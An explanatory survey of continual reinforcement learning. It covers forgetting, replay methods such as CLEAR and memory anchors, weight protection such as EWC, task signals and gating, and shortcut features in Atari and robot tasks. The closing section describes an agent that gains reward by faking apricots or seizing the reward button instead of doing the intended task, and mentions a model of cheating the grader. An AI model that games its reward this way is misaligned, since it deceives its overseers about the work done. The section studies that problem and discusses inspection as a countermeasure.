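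Steven Byrnes (2020) argued in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* that no standard machine learning algorithm could do what the rats did. He was interested in how evolution could give an animal a goal for a situation it had never met. Readers objected that a planning algorithm could do it easily. If the planner knew that the lever brings salt and could calculate the reward for any imagined situation, it would find that salt is now worth having. Byrnes accepted this and limited his claim to algorithms that learn what is rewarding only from past rewards. But he doubts that brains work like the planner, because the real reward depends on hormones, pain receptors and much else that a brain can't easily simulate.

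*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a reinforcement learner with a drive that tracks how far the body is from its ideal state, so the reward for salt can depend on need. This reward alone doesn't explain the rats' behaviour, because they approached the lever before tasting any salt in their new condition. The explanation also needs a mechanism that connects the expected taste to the new need.

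Byrnes now considers the 2020 post out of date and recommends his later one, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). In that account, the brain's learning system predicts that salt is coming, and this prediction is the same before and after the injection. An innate circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem responds to the prediction differently when the body needs salt.

The later post also discusses an experiment in which rats failed a similar test. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty, they didn't favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suggests that timing explains the difference. The salt arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a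 flap. He thinks the predictions that reach the innate circuit fade over even a few seconds and extra steps.

The same line of research offers Byrnes further support. Rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap. Only the action nearest to the food changed immediately with the rats' needs. Byrnes acknowledges other possibilities. Salt may differ from sugar water, or the rats may have once eaten slightly salty food while slightly short of salt and generalised from that. He considers the second explanation less likely.

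The salt experiment therefore suggests a third possibility, that the rats kept everything they had learned about the lever and still reversed their behaviour. The jar robot could do the same if it learned how each twist moves a lid and used that knowledge, together with its current goal, to choose a twist. The policies in the earlier examples instead store the choice itself, even in Drama, the learner with a world model.

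### Repeated reversals

If a learner retains part of each behaviour, switching between them should become easier with practice. Psychologists test this by letting an animal choose between two options and swapping the rewarded one each time the animal has learned to choose it reliably. Rats and monkeys usually make fewer errors with each swap, and some eventually change their choice after a single failure.

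The animal could improve in this way without storing both preferences, by learning a general rule such as "repeat a choice that worked and change one that didn't". A robot that remembered its last twist could use the same rule when jars arrived in batches. The softmax policy acts on its current preference alone, so it can't learn the rule, and practice doesn't speed up its reversals.

Ashley's digit network did improve with repetition. Over eight alternating stages, the average number of images it needed was 117, 123, 49, 35, 27, 22, 21 and 16. It had no memory of recent answers, so it can't have been following a rule to change its answer after a mistake. Its weights must have moved to a region from which it could quickly relearn either pair. Ashley calls the result preliminary and doesn't establish when it would hold. The result also comes from image classification without conflicts, where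 one set of weights can handle both pairs.

Much longer training can have the opposite effect, as in the Atari agents that lost plasticity. The two results are compatible because the digit network was trained on a few hundred images in total and the Atari agents on many millions of frames. Repetition may speed up relearning at first, before a general decline.

Brown and Young suggest a connection between plasticity and their finding that an existing preference for red slowed the growth of a preference for crosses. But their simplified model produces this effect without any decline in the ability to learn. Red already supplied part of the target value, so the cross gained less. An agent that is still able to learn can therefore fail to learn something new because its earlier learning makes it unnecessary. Training the agent on a black cross, where red is no help, would distinguish this from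 a loss of plasticity.

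## Ways to keep both behaviours

Even if the robot can relearn the clockwise turn quickly, it will fail on the first few clockwise jars after every switch. To avoid this, it must keep the old behaviour while learning the new one. Replay does this by continuing to train on old experience. Weight protection limits changes to the weights that the old behaviour depends on. Separation gives each behaviour its own input signal or its own weights. All three can prevent avoidable losses, but only separation can resolve a conflict between the behaviours.

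### Mixing old experience with new

McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both word lists when they mixed the lists together, and replay does the same with stored experience. In reinforcement learning there is a complication, because the stored actions came from an older policy. CLEAR, the method that Rolnick and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles this in three steps:

1. Half of each training batch is new experience, and half comes from a replay buffer.
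2. CLEAR multiplies each replayed policy update by the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one, up to a cap. If the robot once chose a clockwise twist 95% of the time and now chooses it 19% of the time, the update counts for a fifth as much.
3. For replayed experience only, CLEAR penalises the network for departing from its old policy and its old value estimates.

The policy penalty is the KL divergence from the old policy μ to the current policy π:

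$$\sum_a \mu(a)\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

If μ turns 95% of jars clockwise, the penalty is 0 for an unchanged policy, 0.49 for one that turns half the jars each way, and 2.65 for one that turns 95% of jars counter-clockwise.

The buffer therefore has to store the old policy's probabilities and value estimates as well as the observations, actions and rewards. When it is full, CLEAR discards experience at random, so the remainder is a fair sample of all experience so far. In the parking experiment, SAC's buffer dropped the oldest experience first and eventually contained no perpendicular parking.

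Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on the three DMLab tasks that a single network could learn together but not in turn. The scores are again averages over the whole of training:

| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| In turn, CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| In turn, CLEAR without the penalties | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| In turn, CLEAR with replayed experience only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
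| All tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |

CLEAR recovered most of the lost performance, and mixing in old experience contributed more to this than the penalties did. Its scores were almost the same with a buffer of 5 million frames as with one of 450 million, although Rolnick and colleagues observed slightly more forgetting with the smaller buffer.

CLEAR learned a fourth task equally well wherever it was inserted in the sequence, so the growing store of old experience did not slow its learning of that task. A version that trained only on replayed experience did worse the later the task appeared, because the task made up a smaller share of the buffer. *ARROW* (2026) still counts CLEAR among the best methods for learners without a world model.

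None of these tasks conflicted. Suppose CLEAR trained the jar robot on clockwise jars and then on identical-looking counter-clockwise ones. At the start of stage 2, half of each batch rewards one direction and half rewards the other, so the rewards roughly cancel out and the penalty keeps the robot turning clockwise. The buffer then fills with counter-clockwise experience. Once the two stages have lasted equally long, clockwise jars make up half of the buffer but only a quarter of each batch. The rewards now favour counter-clockwise turns three to one, and the robot will switch unless the penalty is strong enough to stop it. Changing the mix changes which way the robot turns, but no mix teaches it to open both kinds of jar. Kessler and colleagues criticise CLEAR because its buffer would hold the same observation and action with different rewards.

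### Choosing which memories to replay

If observations are similar but not identical, the choice of old experience matters a great deal. Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*. Their robots learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, so the network learned to copy demonstrations and never received a reward.

Researchers used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks, and trained on each suite's tasks in sequence while replaying a random sample of old data. In LIBERO-Goal, a suite whose tasks all share the same scene and objects, they measured how learning each new task changed success on each earlier one, which gave 80 pairs of tasks over three training orders. Success on the earlier task fell by about 20 percentage points on average in the worst five pairs, while the average change across the other 75 was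 close to zero.

In one of the worst pairs, the robot learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and later to put the bowl on a plate. Success on the first task dropped by 24 points, and the robot started grabbing the bowl instead of the cheese. The tasks required different movements, but the network represented the two situations similarly, perhaps because the objects were close together and both instructions contained the word "bowl".

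The average for the 75 pairs hides some losses because recoveries offset them. When learning a new task made the robot worse at an old one, its performance on the old task often recovered while it learned the next. Choosing the worst five pairs after seeing the results also exaggerates their average somewhat, since chance partly determines which pairs rank worst. Even so, the damage was clearly concentrated in a few pairs.

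Du and colleagues then looked for the old data that would protect against such losses. They call these data *memory anchors*. Before training on a new task, they search in three steps:

1. *Find new situations that look familiar.* They pass the new demonstrations through the current network and keep the moments whose internal representations lie close to those of old data.
2. *Find where the old policy would do something else.* They add noise to the demonstrated action and let the current policy correct it. If the policy pulls the action far from the demonstration, the two disagree.
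3. *Retrieve the matching memories.* They search the old data for the moments closest to these points of disagreement.

For the jar robot, the search would select old images of the gripper about to touch the lid. Images of the arm crossing the table would matter less, because the arm moves the same way in both tasks.

Du and colleagues tested whether these memories matter by removing the top 10% of anchors from the old data and drawing a buffer of 1,000 samples from the rest. Forgetting rose more than 4.5-fold across the four suites. In LIBERO-Goal, it rose from 0.05 to 0.40, while the robot learned new tasks about as well as before. The reverse experiment used a buffer of 1% of the old data and reserved a tenth of that buffer for anchors. Forgetting fell by 63% in the six most conflicting pairs of each suite.

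The average benefit was smaller. Forgetting over all tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.11 in LIBERO-Goal but did not improve in LIBERO-Long, where the tasks differ more in appearance. The 63% may also be partly a statistical effect, because Du and colleagues chose the worst pairs from runs with random replay, and pairs chosen for doing badly tend to do better in the next run whatever the method.

It is also less certain that memories are valuable because the actions disagree. Forgetting in LIBERO-Goal was 0.11 with the second step, the only one that considers actions, and 0.13 without it, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from replaying old situations that resemble the new ones. Withholding the anchors also meant that the robot did not practise whole stretches of some old tasks, which could cause forgetting even without opposed actions.

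Du and colleagues also built a real version of the jar robot. It learned to open a counter-clockwise jar, then a clockwise jar, then one whose lid lifts straight off. The jars had the same shape but different labels and lid textures, so the robot could tell them apart by camera. Without replay, it forgot the earlier jars almost completely. With 1,000 random memories to replay, it learned to open the clockwise jar but forgot how to open the counter-clockwise one. With 5,000, it remembered the counter-clockwise jar but turned the clockwise jar the wrong way in 15 of 20 attempts. With anchors in a buffer of the same size, it made that mistake in only 3 of 20. Its final success rate across all three jars was 1.7 times as high as with random replay.

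The robot that failed on the clockwise jar had still learned how to open it. When the experimenters turned the lid 15 to 20 degrees in the correct direction, the robot finished opening the jar. The two behaviours interfered with each other only at the start, when the jars looked most alike.

The search needs access to the network's internal representations and its old training data, and has to run again for every new task. It is also harder to use in reinforcement learning, because the second step compares the old policy with demonstrations of the correct new action, and a reinforcement learner isn't given the correct action when stage 2 begins. It would have to find some rewarded counter-clockwise turns before it could search for the memories that conflict with them, and by then it might already have begun to forget.

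### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no old experience. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it as a rough counterpart to the way brains seem to stabilise the connections that a learned skill depends on. When training on task A ends, EWC records the value of each weight, $w_i^{\text{old}}$, and an estimate of its importance, $F_i$. During task B, it minimises

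$$L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task alone, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on more important weights. The *Fisher information* measures a weight's importance as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's output with respect to that weight, so a weight that hardly affects the output can move freely.

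Without the dimmer, the earlier example with red and green jars has only two weights, w₁ for the lid and w₂ for colour. The value of a clockwise twist is w₁ + 0.5w₂ for a red jar and w₁ − 0.5w₂ for a green one. Stage 1 rewards clockwise twists on both, equally often, and ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so both values are 1. In a linear model like this one, with errors of unit variance, a weight's importance is the average square of its input, which is 1 for the lid and 0.25 for colour.

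Stage 2 uses only green jars, and clockwise twists now earn no reward. Without protection, the weights move to (0.2, 0.4), and the value for red jars drops to 0.4, as before. EWC penalises changes to the colour weight less than changes to the lid weight. With a small λ, the weights end up near (0.5, 1), which gives red jars a value of 1 and green jars a value of 0, so the robot learns the new rule for green jars and keeps the old one for red.

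The green jars themselves are a conflict. If $L_{\text{new}}$ is half the squared error, the value of a clockwise twist on a green jar settles at

$$\frac{\lambda}{2+\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.1 this is 0.05, so the robot adopts the new direction. With λ = 2 it is 0.5, and the two directions are tied. With λ = 10 it is 0.83, and the robot continues to turn green jars clockwise however long stage 2 lasts. Depending on λ, EWC can let the new behaviour replace the old one, prevent the robot from learning it, or produce something in between, but no λ makes the robot good at both. In the two-digit test by Kessler and colleagues, the new behaviour almost completely replaced the old one under EWC.

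Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on a DQN learner, using sets of ten Atari games that each recurred several times during training. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total never rose above 1 because the learner could play only one game at a time. With EWC, it learned to play several, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have.

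This was an important early result, but the experiment relied on more than EWC. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, and each game had its own replay buffer and some weights of its own. A separate model identified which game was being played. Replacing its guesses with the correct labels improved performance only modestly, which is unsurprising for games that look so different. The experiment therefore shows little about conflicting behaviours.

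Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found a weakness in EWC's importance estimates. They added noise to a trained network only in directions that should not have affected its output, according to the estimates. The network's score fell as much as when they also added noise to weights of slight importance. EWC therefore seems to leave unprotected some weights that the old behaviour needs.

Later tests show the drawbacks of protecting earlier behaviours more directly. In *Multi-task Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Ribeiro, Melo and Dias (2019) trained a network on two Atari shooting games, Space Invaders and Demon Attack, and then on a third, Phoenix. The network scored 534 on Space Invaders before the switch to Phoenix.

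| λ | Space Invaders after Phoenix | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no protection) | 80 | 8,587 |
| 50 | 548 | 5,791 |
| 100 | 439 | 6,243 |

EWC preserved performance on the old game but lowered the score on the new one by about 30%. In the last two rows, more protection went with a lower score on the old game and a higher score on the new one, the opposite of what we would expect. Ribeiro and colleagues ran each setting only once, so that difference is probably noise. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication with image classifiers, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found a milder trade-off, with much less forgetting and slightly worse learning of new tasks.

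EWC stores only two extra numbers per weight, but recording them requires knowing when one task ends. Each further task adds another set of constraints on the weights. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these constraints also make it harder for later learning to improve old skills. When Rolnick and colleagues compared EWC with CLEAR on a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did significantly better. On some games, EWC did worse over the whole of training than a network with no protection, which forgot quickly but also relearned quickly.

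Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, penalise changes in the policy itself, because the size of a change in the weights doesn't reliably show how much behaviour will change. Their learner has a chain of eight networks, of which only the first chooses actions. KL penalties keep each network's policy close to those of its neighbours and to its own recent policy. The penalty on a network's own changes is four times as strong as the previous network's, so the last network changes very slowly and pulls the others back towards older behaviour. The method doesn't require a signal when the task changes.

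Kaplanis and colleagues switched between two tasks every million steps, for example between simulated humanoids with small and big legs. On the humanoids, policy consolidation kept improving at both tasks, while none of the PPO learners they compared it with learned both. The slow networks, tested on their own, also got worse soon after each switch, so they did not hold intact copies of the old policy. When the tasks switched much faster, the learner struggled to change between them. Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that one network may not easily hold both policies, and that a task label might help.

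### Signals, gates and added networks

The simplest task signal is an extra input. Suppose all jars look the same, and the robot's log-odds of turning one clockwise are

$$ws + b$$

where s is the signal. We want log-odds of 3 for clockwise jars, which means turning 95% of them clockwise, and −3 for the others. Without a signal, only b is left, and it can't be both 3 and −3.

Now each clockwise jar has a sticker, and s is 1 with a sticker and 0 without. Both w and b start at zero, and stage 1 raises each to 1.5. Stage 2 has no stickers, so training changes only b, which falls to −3. On a jar with a sticker, the log-odds are now 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so the robot turns it clockwise only 18% of the time, even though the sticker distinguishes the two kinds of jar. The weights w = 6 and b = −3 would have worked for both kinds, and replaying a few jars with stickers would have led the robot to them.

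If s is instead 1 for the word "clockwise" and −1 for "counter-clockwise", the robot keeps both behaviours without any replay. Stage 1 again ends with w and b at 1.5. Stage 2 raises w to 3 and lowers b to 0. Because the two change by the same amount, the log-odds for "clockwise" are still 3. In a real network, the signal passes through layers that the two tasks share. A well-chosen code can reduce the overlap there, but usually can't remove it.

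This robot needs the signal to be right, because it opens only 5% of jars when given the wrong word. If the word is right 80% of the time, it opens 77%, and if the word is right less than half the time, it would do better to guess. With no word (s = 0), it turns half the jars each way. The sticker robot with w = 6 and b = −3 does worse without its signal, because it treats a missing sticker as an instruction to turn counterclockwise. If the sticker falls off a clockwise jar, the robot will turn the jar the wrong way 95% of the time. When nobody can supply a signal, the learner has to infer the task from feedback, as OWL's bandit does.

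A signal can also be accidental. In an early attempt at Du and colleagues' jar experiment, the lighting differed slightly between jars, and the robot learned all of them well even with random replay. The difficulties appeared only once the researchers made the lighting the same. They regard this as anecdotal. A robot that had learned to tell jars apart by the lighting would presumably fail if the lighting changed.

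*Gating* uses the signal to switch parts of the network on and off, so that different tasks train different weights. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a simple case with two tasks. The modellers set the connections from the signal by hand so that the signal excited each hidden unit in one task and inhibited it in the other. The network then learned the tasks in sequence without forgetting the first.

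If each of many tasks had its own hidden units, each would get a very small share of the network. Masse, Grant and Freedman instead switched off a random 80% of the hidden units for each task, according to *Catastrophic Forgetting*, an online summary of their work. A weight between two hidden layers is active only if the units at both ends are on, which happens in 4% of tasks, so any two tasks share few of these weights. After a hundred tasks, though, an average weight has been used in four of them, and each of those tasks can overwrite what the previous one stored.

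This may be why gating alone did worse than a weight-protection method similar to EWC in the tests reported in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024). Combining the two worked better than using either one alone. Gating leaves more weights that few earlier tasks have used, and the protection method can let those weights change freely. Most of the tests were on image classification, but the combination also reduced forgetting in a network that learned a series of eye-movement tasks through reinforcement learning.

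A stronger approach is to add new weights for each task and freeze the old ones. Progressive networks add a new column of layers per task, while OWL adds fewer weights by giving each task a separate head and sharing the earlier layers. If everything an old behaviour uses is frozen, later training can't damage it, even if the new behaviour is its exact opposite. However, the network grows with every task, and something still has to choose which part to use, where a wrong choice has the same effect as giving the wrong signal.

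### A comparison on robot models

*Simple Recipe Works* compares all three families in reinforcement learning on vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The table gives results for LIBERO-Spatial, where the model's success rate was about 57% before training. Forgetting is the average drop in success rate, in percentage points.

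| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| EWC | 66.1% | 0.7 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2% | 0.6 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 73.4% | 4.7 |
| Added weights for each task | 79.6% | 0.0 |
| All tasks at once | 85.8% | – |

Dark Experience Replay stores the network's old outputs along with old data, much like CLEAR. Plain training forgot almost nothing, so the comparison shows how much improvement is lost with each method when there is little forgetting to prevent, but not which method prevents forgetting best. EWC lost more than half of the improvement that plain training achieved. Adding weights lost little, but learning one task could not help with the next, whereas plain training slightly improved the model's success on tasks it had not yet trained on.

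Such models don't always resist forgetting this well. Du and colleagues trained one by imitation on LIBERO-Goal with a replay buffer holding 1% of the old data, and its success on earlier tasks dropped by 45 percentage points on average. Adding memory anchors reduced the drop to 35 points. In both studies, the instructions identified the task, so neither study tested how these methods perform when the same input requires opposite actions.

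## What raw sensor inputs cannot teach

A sticker that shows which way a jar opens is useful only if the robot's network responds to it. A learner given only pixels and a reward isn't told which parts of the image matter. It keeps whatever features helped to predict reward during training, and these may miss a difference that any person would see. If two situations need different actions but produce the same features, the learner treats them as one situation with conflicting correct actions, even though they are different in the world.

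When a sensor determines the reward, training makes the policy good at producing a certain sensor reading. That usually means producing the result the trainers wanted, but not always, and better vision alone doesn't fix the mismatch.

### Features that merge two situations

Suppose every lid has a colour and a small printed mark. The mark shows which way the thread runs, and the colour means nothing. By chance, though, all the red jars in stage 1 open clockwise and all the green ones open counter-clockwise, so the robot could go by either. The colour covers the whole lid and the mark only a few pixels. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for green, and let m be 0.1 for a clockwise mark and −0.1 for a counter-clockwise one. The log-odds of a clockwise twist are

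$$w_c c + w_m m$$

Both weights start at zero, and each gradient step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the mark's weight is always a tenth of the colour's. When the robot turns red jars clockwise 95% of the time, the log-odds of a clockwise turn are 3, with 2.97 coming from the colour and 0.03 from the mark.

In stage 2 the trainers use only red jars that open counter-clockwise. Their different mark barely affects the policy's output, so the log-odds of a clockwise turn start at 2.94 and the robot turns 95% of these jars the wrong way. Training on them until their log-odds reach −3 also lowers the log-odds for the original red jars to −2.82, so the robot now turns the original jars clockwise only 6% of the time.

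The robot has lost the old behaviour almost as thoroughly as if the jars were identical. But the images differ, so the limit of one half for identical observations doesn't apply, and with a weight of 30 on the mark and 0 on the colour, the robot would open nearly all the jars. Replaying old red jars would push the weights in that direction, though slowly, because the mark's input is so small. If an early layer of a deep network dropped the mark altogether, the later layers would receive identical inputs for jars that need different actions, and retraining only those layers couldn't resolve the conflict.

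### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Something similar happens in the Atari game Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents trained on Pong learn to rely on the opponent's paddle to track the ball. Maps of which pixels influence the agent don't reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. This reliance shows only when someone changes the game, for example by freezing the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before and is no harder to hit, but the agent plays much worse.

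Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such shortcuts across Atari games. They edited the games' memory to create more than 200 variations, most of which make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. One stops all the cars in Freeway, where the player has to cross a road, and another moves the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one to three pixels. They then tested agents that had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The tests covered 17 games, with one to four variations of each, and the agents received no further training.

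Every algorithm scored worse overall on variations of the games than on the originals. Human volunteers also played 15 of the games. On those 15, IMPALA, the pixel-based method that held up best, lost more than half its score in ten. The volunteers practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a variation for 15. Their scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze.

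The comparison favours people somewhat, because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. That may explain part of the gap, but not why the agents got worse at games that had become easier.

The agents can learn the variations if they train on them, so a second stage of training against the frozen opponent would probably fix their play there. Ordinary Pong and the altered version don't conflict, since an agent that tracked the ball would win both. But a policy that relies on the opponent's paddle has to respond differently to the same paddle height in each version, so the second stage could damage the first behaviour unnecessarily.

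### Changing only the picture

Some of the Atari variations change the rules as well as the picture, whereas *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) changes only the picture. The learner plays a simple platform game with fixed physics and rewards, while 93 settings control things such as the background, the lighting and the character's appearance. The benchmark uses these settings to create 34 pairs of training and test conditions, in six groups. Each pair isolates one type of visual change.

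If the game draws state s as image o with probability O(o | s), a policy that acts on images amounts to a policy over states:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O(o \mid s)$$

Since the underlying game stays fixed, any change in the score must come from a change in this sum. Suppose the jar robot turns a certain jar the right way 95% of the time in daylight and 20% of the time under a lamp. If the lamp is on half the time, the robot succeeds 57.5% of the time overall, even though the jar hasn't changed.

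Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO with an ordinary image network. Its success rate often collapsed when the test used a different background or altered the picture's colours and lighting. Changing the character's appearance did much less harm. Under several changes, the character still ran forwards but didn't finish the level, so a reward for progress could have hidden the failure.

Researchers are still working on how to make reinforcement learners cope with changes in appearance. *VIGOR* (2026) tests its method with recoloured robots, shifted cameras and natural videos playing in the background. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes such changes from changes in layout, physics or goals, which need other remedies.

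A learner could safely ignore backgrounds and lights. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025) built a task in which the picture matters. The game cuts a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid with one empty space and shuffles it, and the learner has to restore it. The rules and possible arrangements are always the same, but each episode uses a photograph from a fixed pool, which the experimenters can enlarge. The table gives the training steps, in millions, that each learner needed to reach 80% success, with training capped at 10 million.

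| Learner | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.75 | 7.80 | 9.73 |
| PPO, vision pretrained on similar images | 0.95 | 5.55 | 9.17 |
| PPO, vision pretrained on other images | 1.34 | 7.03 | 9.70 |
| SAC | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.03 |
| SAC, with random colour changes | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| DreamerV3, which learns a world model | 0.42 | 1.23 | 1.44 |

PPO failed with 20 images and SAC with 50. DreamerV3 learned well with 50 and made some progress with 100, but it learned nothing useful in preliminary runs with 10,000 or more. When de Oliveira and colleagues tested the trained agents on unseen photographs, almost all had success rates near 0%. The few successes probably came from puzzles that started nearly solved.

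De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the agents memorised the photographs. This fits the data, since a learner that had found a general method, such as matching the edges of neighbouring tiles, shouldn't need so many more steps for each new photograph. Training on a single photograph also gives an agent no reason to learn that the photograph could change. But no agent mastered a pool of thousands, so the experiment can't show whether one that did would cope with new photographs.

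### A red cube that turns blue

*Evaluating the Perception, Understanding, and Forgetting of Progressive Neural Networks* (Güitta-López, Boal and López-López, 2026) retrained its agents after changing the picture, which none of these tests did. It first trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a red cube, using 64 × 64 pixel camera images, until the arm succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes. Making the robot blue then reduced its accuracy to 51.7%, and making the cube blue reduced it to 49.7%, the largest drop in the study.

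Blue may have done so much damage because the red cube and the mostly orange robot contain no blue, so training did little to make the network's first layers use that colour channel. Güitta-López and colleagues also point out that a blue cube stands out poorly against the green ground and the robot's black shadow.

For three of the new scenes, they then added a second, smaller column to the network and trained it there. As usual in a progressive network, the first column stayed frozen and passed its features to the new one. Finally, they tested the second column in the original scene.

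| New scene | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy back in the original scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cube | 78.8% | 99.0% | 83.7% |
| White ground and sky | 69.8% | 94.7% | 80.9% |
| Blue cube | 49.7% | 85.6% | 99.8% |

The arm has to make the same movements whatever the colours, so the scenes don't conflict, but the second column still partly forgot the original task in the two scenes where it had mastered the new one. Güitta-López and colleagues suggest that it had come to rely on its own new features. In the blue-cube scene, it learned the new task less well and seems to have kept relying on the frozen column, which still handled red cubes almost perfectly.

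The study shows that a new column with access to all the old features won't necessarily reproduce the old behaviour. It doesn't show that freezing fails, because the first column hadn't changed and could presumably still reach the red cube every time if something, such as the cube's colour, switched control back to it. The pattern is uncertain because the listed settings give only one training seed. A second design without a memory layer learned two of the new scenes so badly (33% and 28% accuracy) that its scores on the old task are weak evidence about forgetting.

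### Masks, sharper images and pretrained vision

One remedy is to remove irrelevant parts of the picture before it reaches the learner. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) ran an object detector on each Atari frame and blanked out everything outside the boxes it drew. They trained PPO on several versions of these masked frames, then tested it in Pong with the opponent that freezes. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

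| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 21 | −4.4 |
| Objects only, in their own colours | 21 | 20.0 |
| Objects as plain white boxes | 21 | 11.3 |
| Each type of object in a separate image | 21 | 12.4 |
| List of object positions and properties | 21 | −21.0 |

Masking the background almost eliminated the problem in the second row. More surprisingly, the learner in the last row lost every point even though it received the exact position of the ball, with no pixels to interpret. So the shortcut comes from having two good predictors of reward and no reason to prefer the right one, not from pixels as such. Blüml and colleagues think the masks helped because image networks process neighbouring pixels together, and the ball is right next to the agent's own paddle when it bounces.

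Masks protected agents much better against changes in colour than against changes in rules, and Delfosse and colleagues found the same for other learners that represent objects. Masking can also remove useful information. All the agents did about equally well on the original River Raid, but in a variation that alters the river, the agent with the full picture scored about 6,700 and the masked agents scored under 3,000. A likely reason is that the masks had erased the river.

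Shrinking an image sometimes removes useful detail before the network receives it. An arrow on a lid may point left or right in the camera's picture but become the same grey smudge either way when software reduces the picture to 64 × 64 pixels. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, varied the resolution of 16 computer-generated games from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels without changing how much of the scene was visible. In one of these games, it is hard to tell which way the player's fish is facing at the usual 64 × 64.

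The standard network, Impala, gained little from sharper images. It feeds every position in its final feature map to the next layer as a separate input, so the number of weights in that layer grows with the square of the resolution. A variant called Impoola averages each feature over the whole image instead. Its best score on new levels was 0.674, at the highest resolution, while Impala's best was 0.527. For the widest version of Impoola, the gap between training levels and new levels shrank from about 0.30 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest. The games that gained most involve small or distant objects.

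Trumpp and colleagues report a 28% gain, from 0.527 to 0.674, but this compares two kinds of network. Going from a narrower Impoola at 64 × 64 to the widest one at 112 × 112 improved the score by about 18%, partly because of the extra width. Training at the higher resolution also took about 2.7 times as long. Sharper images can restore a distinction lost when the picture was shrunk, but they can't make the reward favour the ball over the opponent's paddle.

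A third option is to use a pretrained vision network, which might already have learned the right features from other images. In the sliding puzzles, pretraining cut PPO's training steps by almost half with one photograph but by very little with ten (see the table above), and the pretrained agents failed on new photographs like the rest. Random colour changes during training, a much simpler technique, helped SAC more than pretraining did. But the pretrained networks were small, so we can't conclude much about large vision models from these results.

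Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning has reached superhuman scores on every Atari game, and IMPALA's average stayed superhuman even on the altered games. Pixels and a reward are clearly enough to learn difficult behaviour. But when two features predict the reward equally well, the policy can learn which one it should use only from experience in which their predictions differ. In Pong, training against an opponent that sometimes freezes would provide that experience.

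### An apricot on a plate

Even if a learner's vision is perfect, its reward may not match the intended goal. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page on an AI alignment wiki, describes an agent meant to put an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a camera image of the room, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. The reward matches the goal as long as delivering a real apricot is the only way to get the button pressed. It no longer matches if the agent can easily make fakes that fool the person, or can gain control of the button or its signal.

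Arbital turns this into a two-stage toy problem. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the world, and E₁ is 1 when an apricot is on the plate. In stage 1, the trainers restrict the agent's actions so that the variables needed for cheating all stay at zero, and the reward then equals E₁. In stage 2, they lift the restriction, and some ways of cheating earn the reward more easily than delivering apricots does. Arbital's prediction is that an ordinary learner will deliver apricots in stage 1 and cheat in stage 2. Geodesic's model of honest work and cheating the grader has the same pattern, in which the action with the higher reward eventually displaces the other.

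The trainers could add a third stage of training to correct this, but they need some way to detect fakes. If the fake looks exactly like an apricot to both the camera and the person, no reward based on what they see can favour the real one. An inspector could instead cut open the apricots on some plates and withhold the reward for fakes. If the agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts to deliver a real apricot and a fake always gets past the camera, faking earns less on average once the inspector checks more than 20% of plates.

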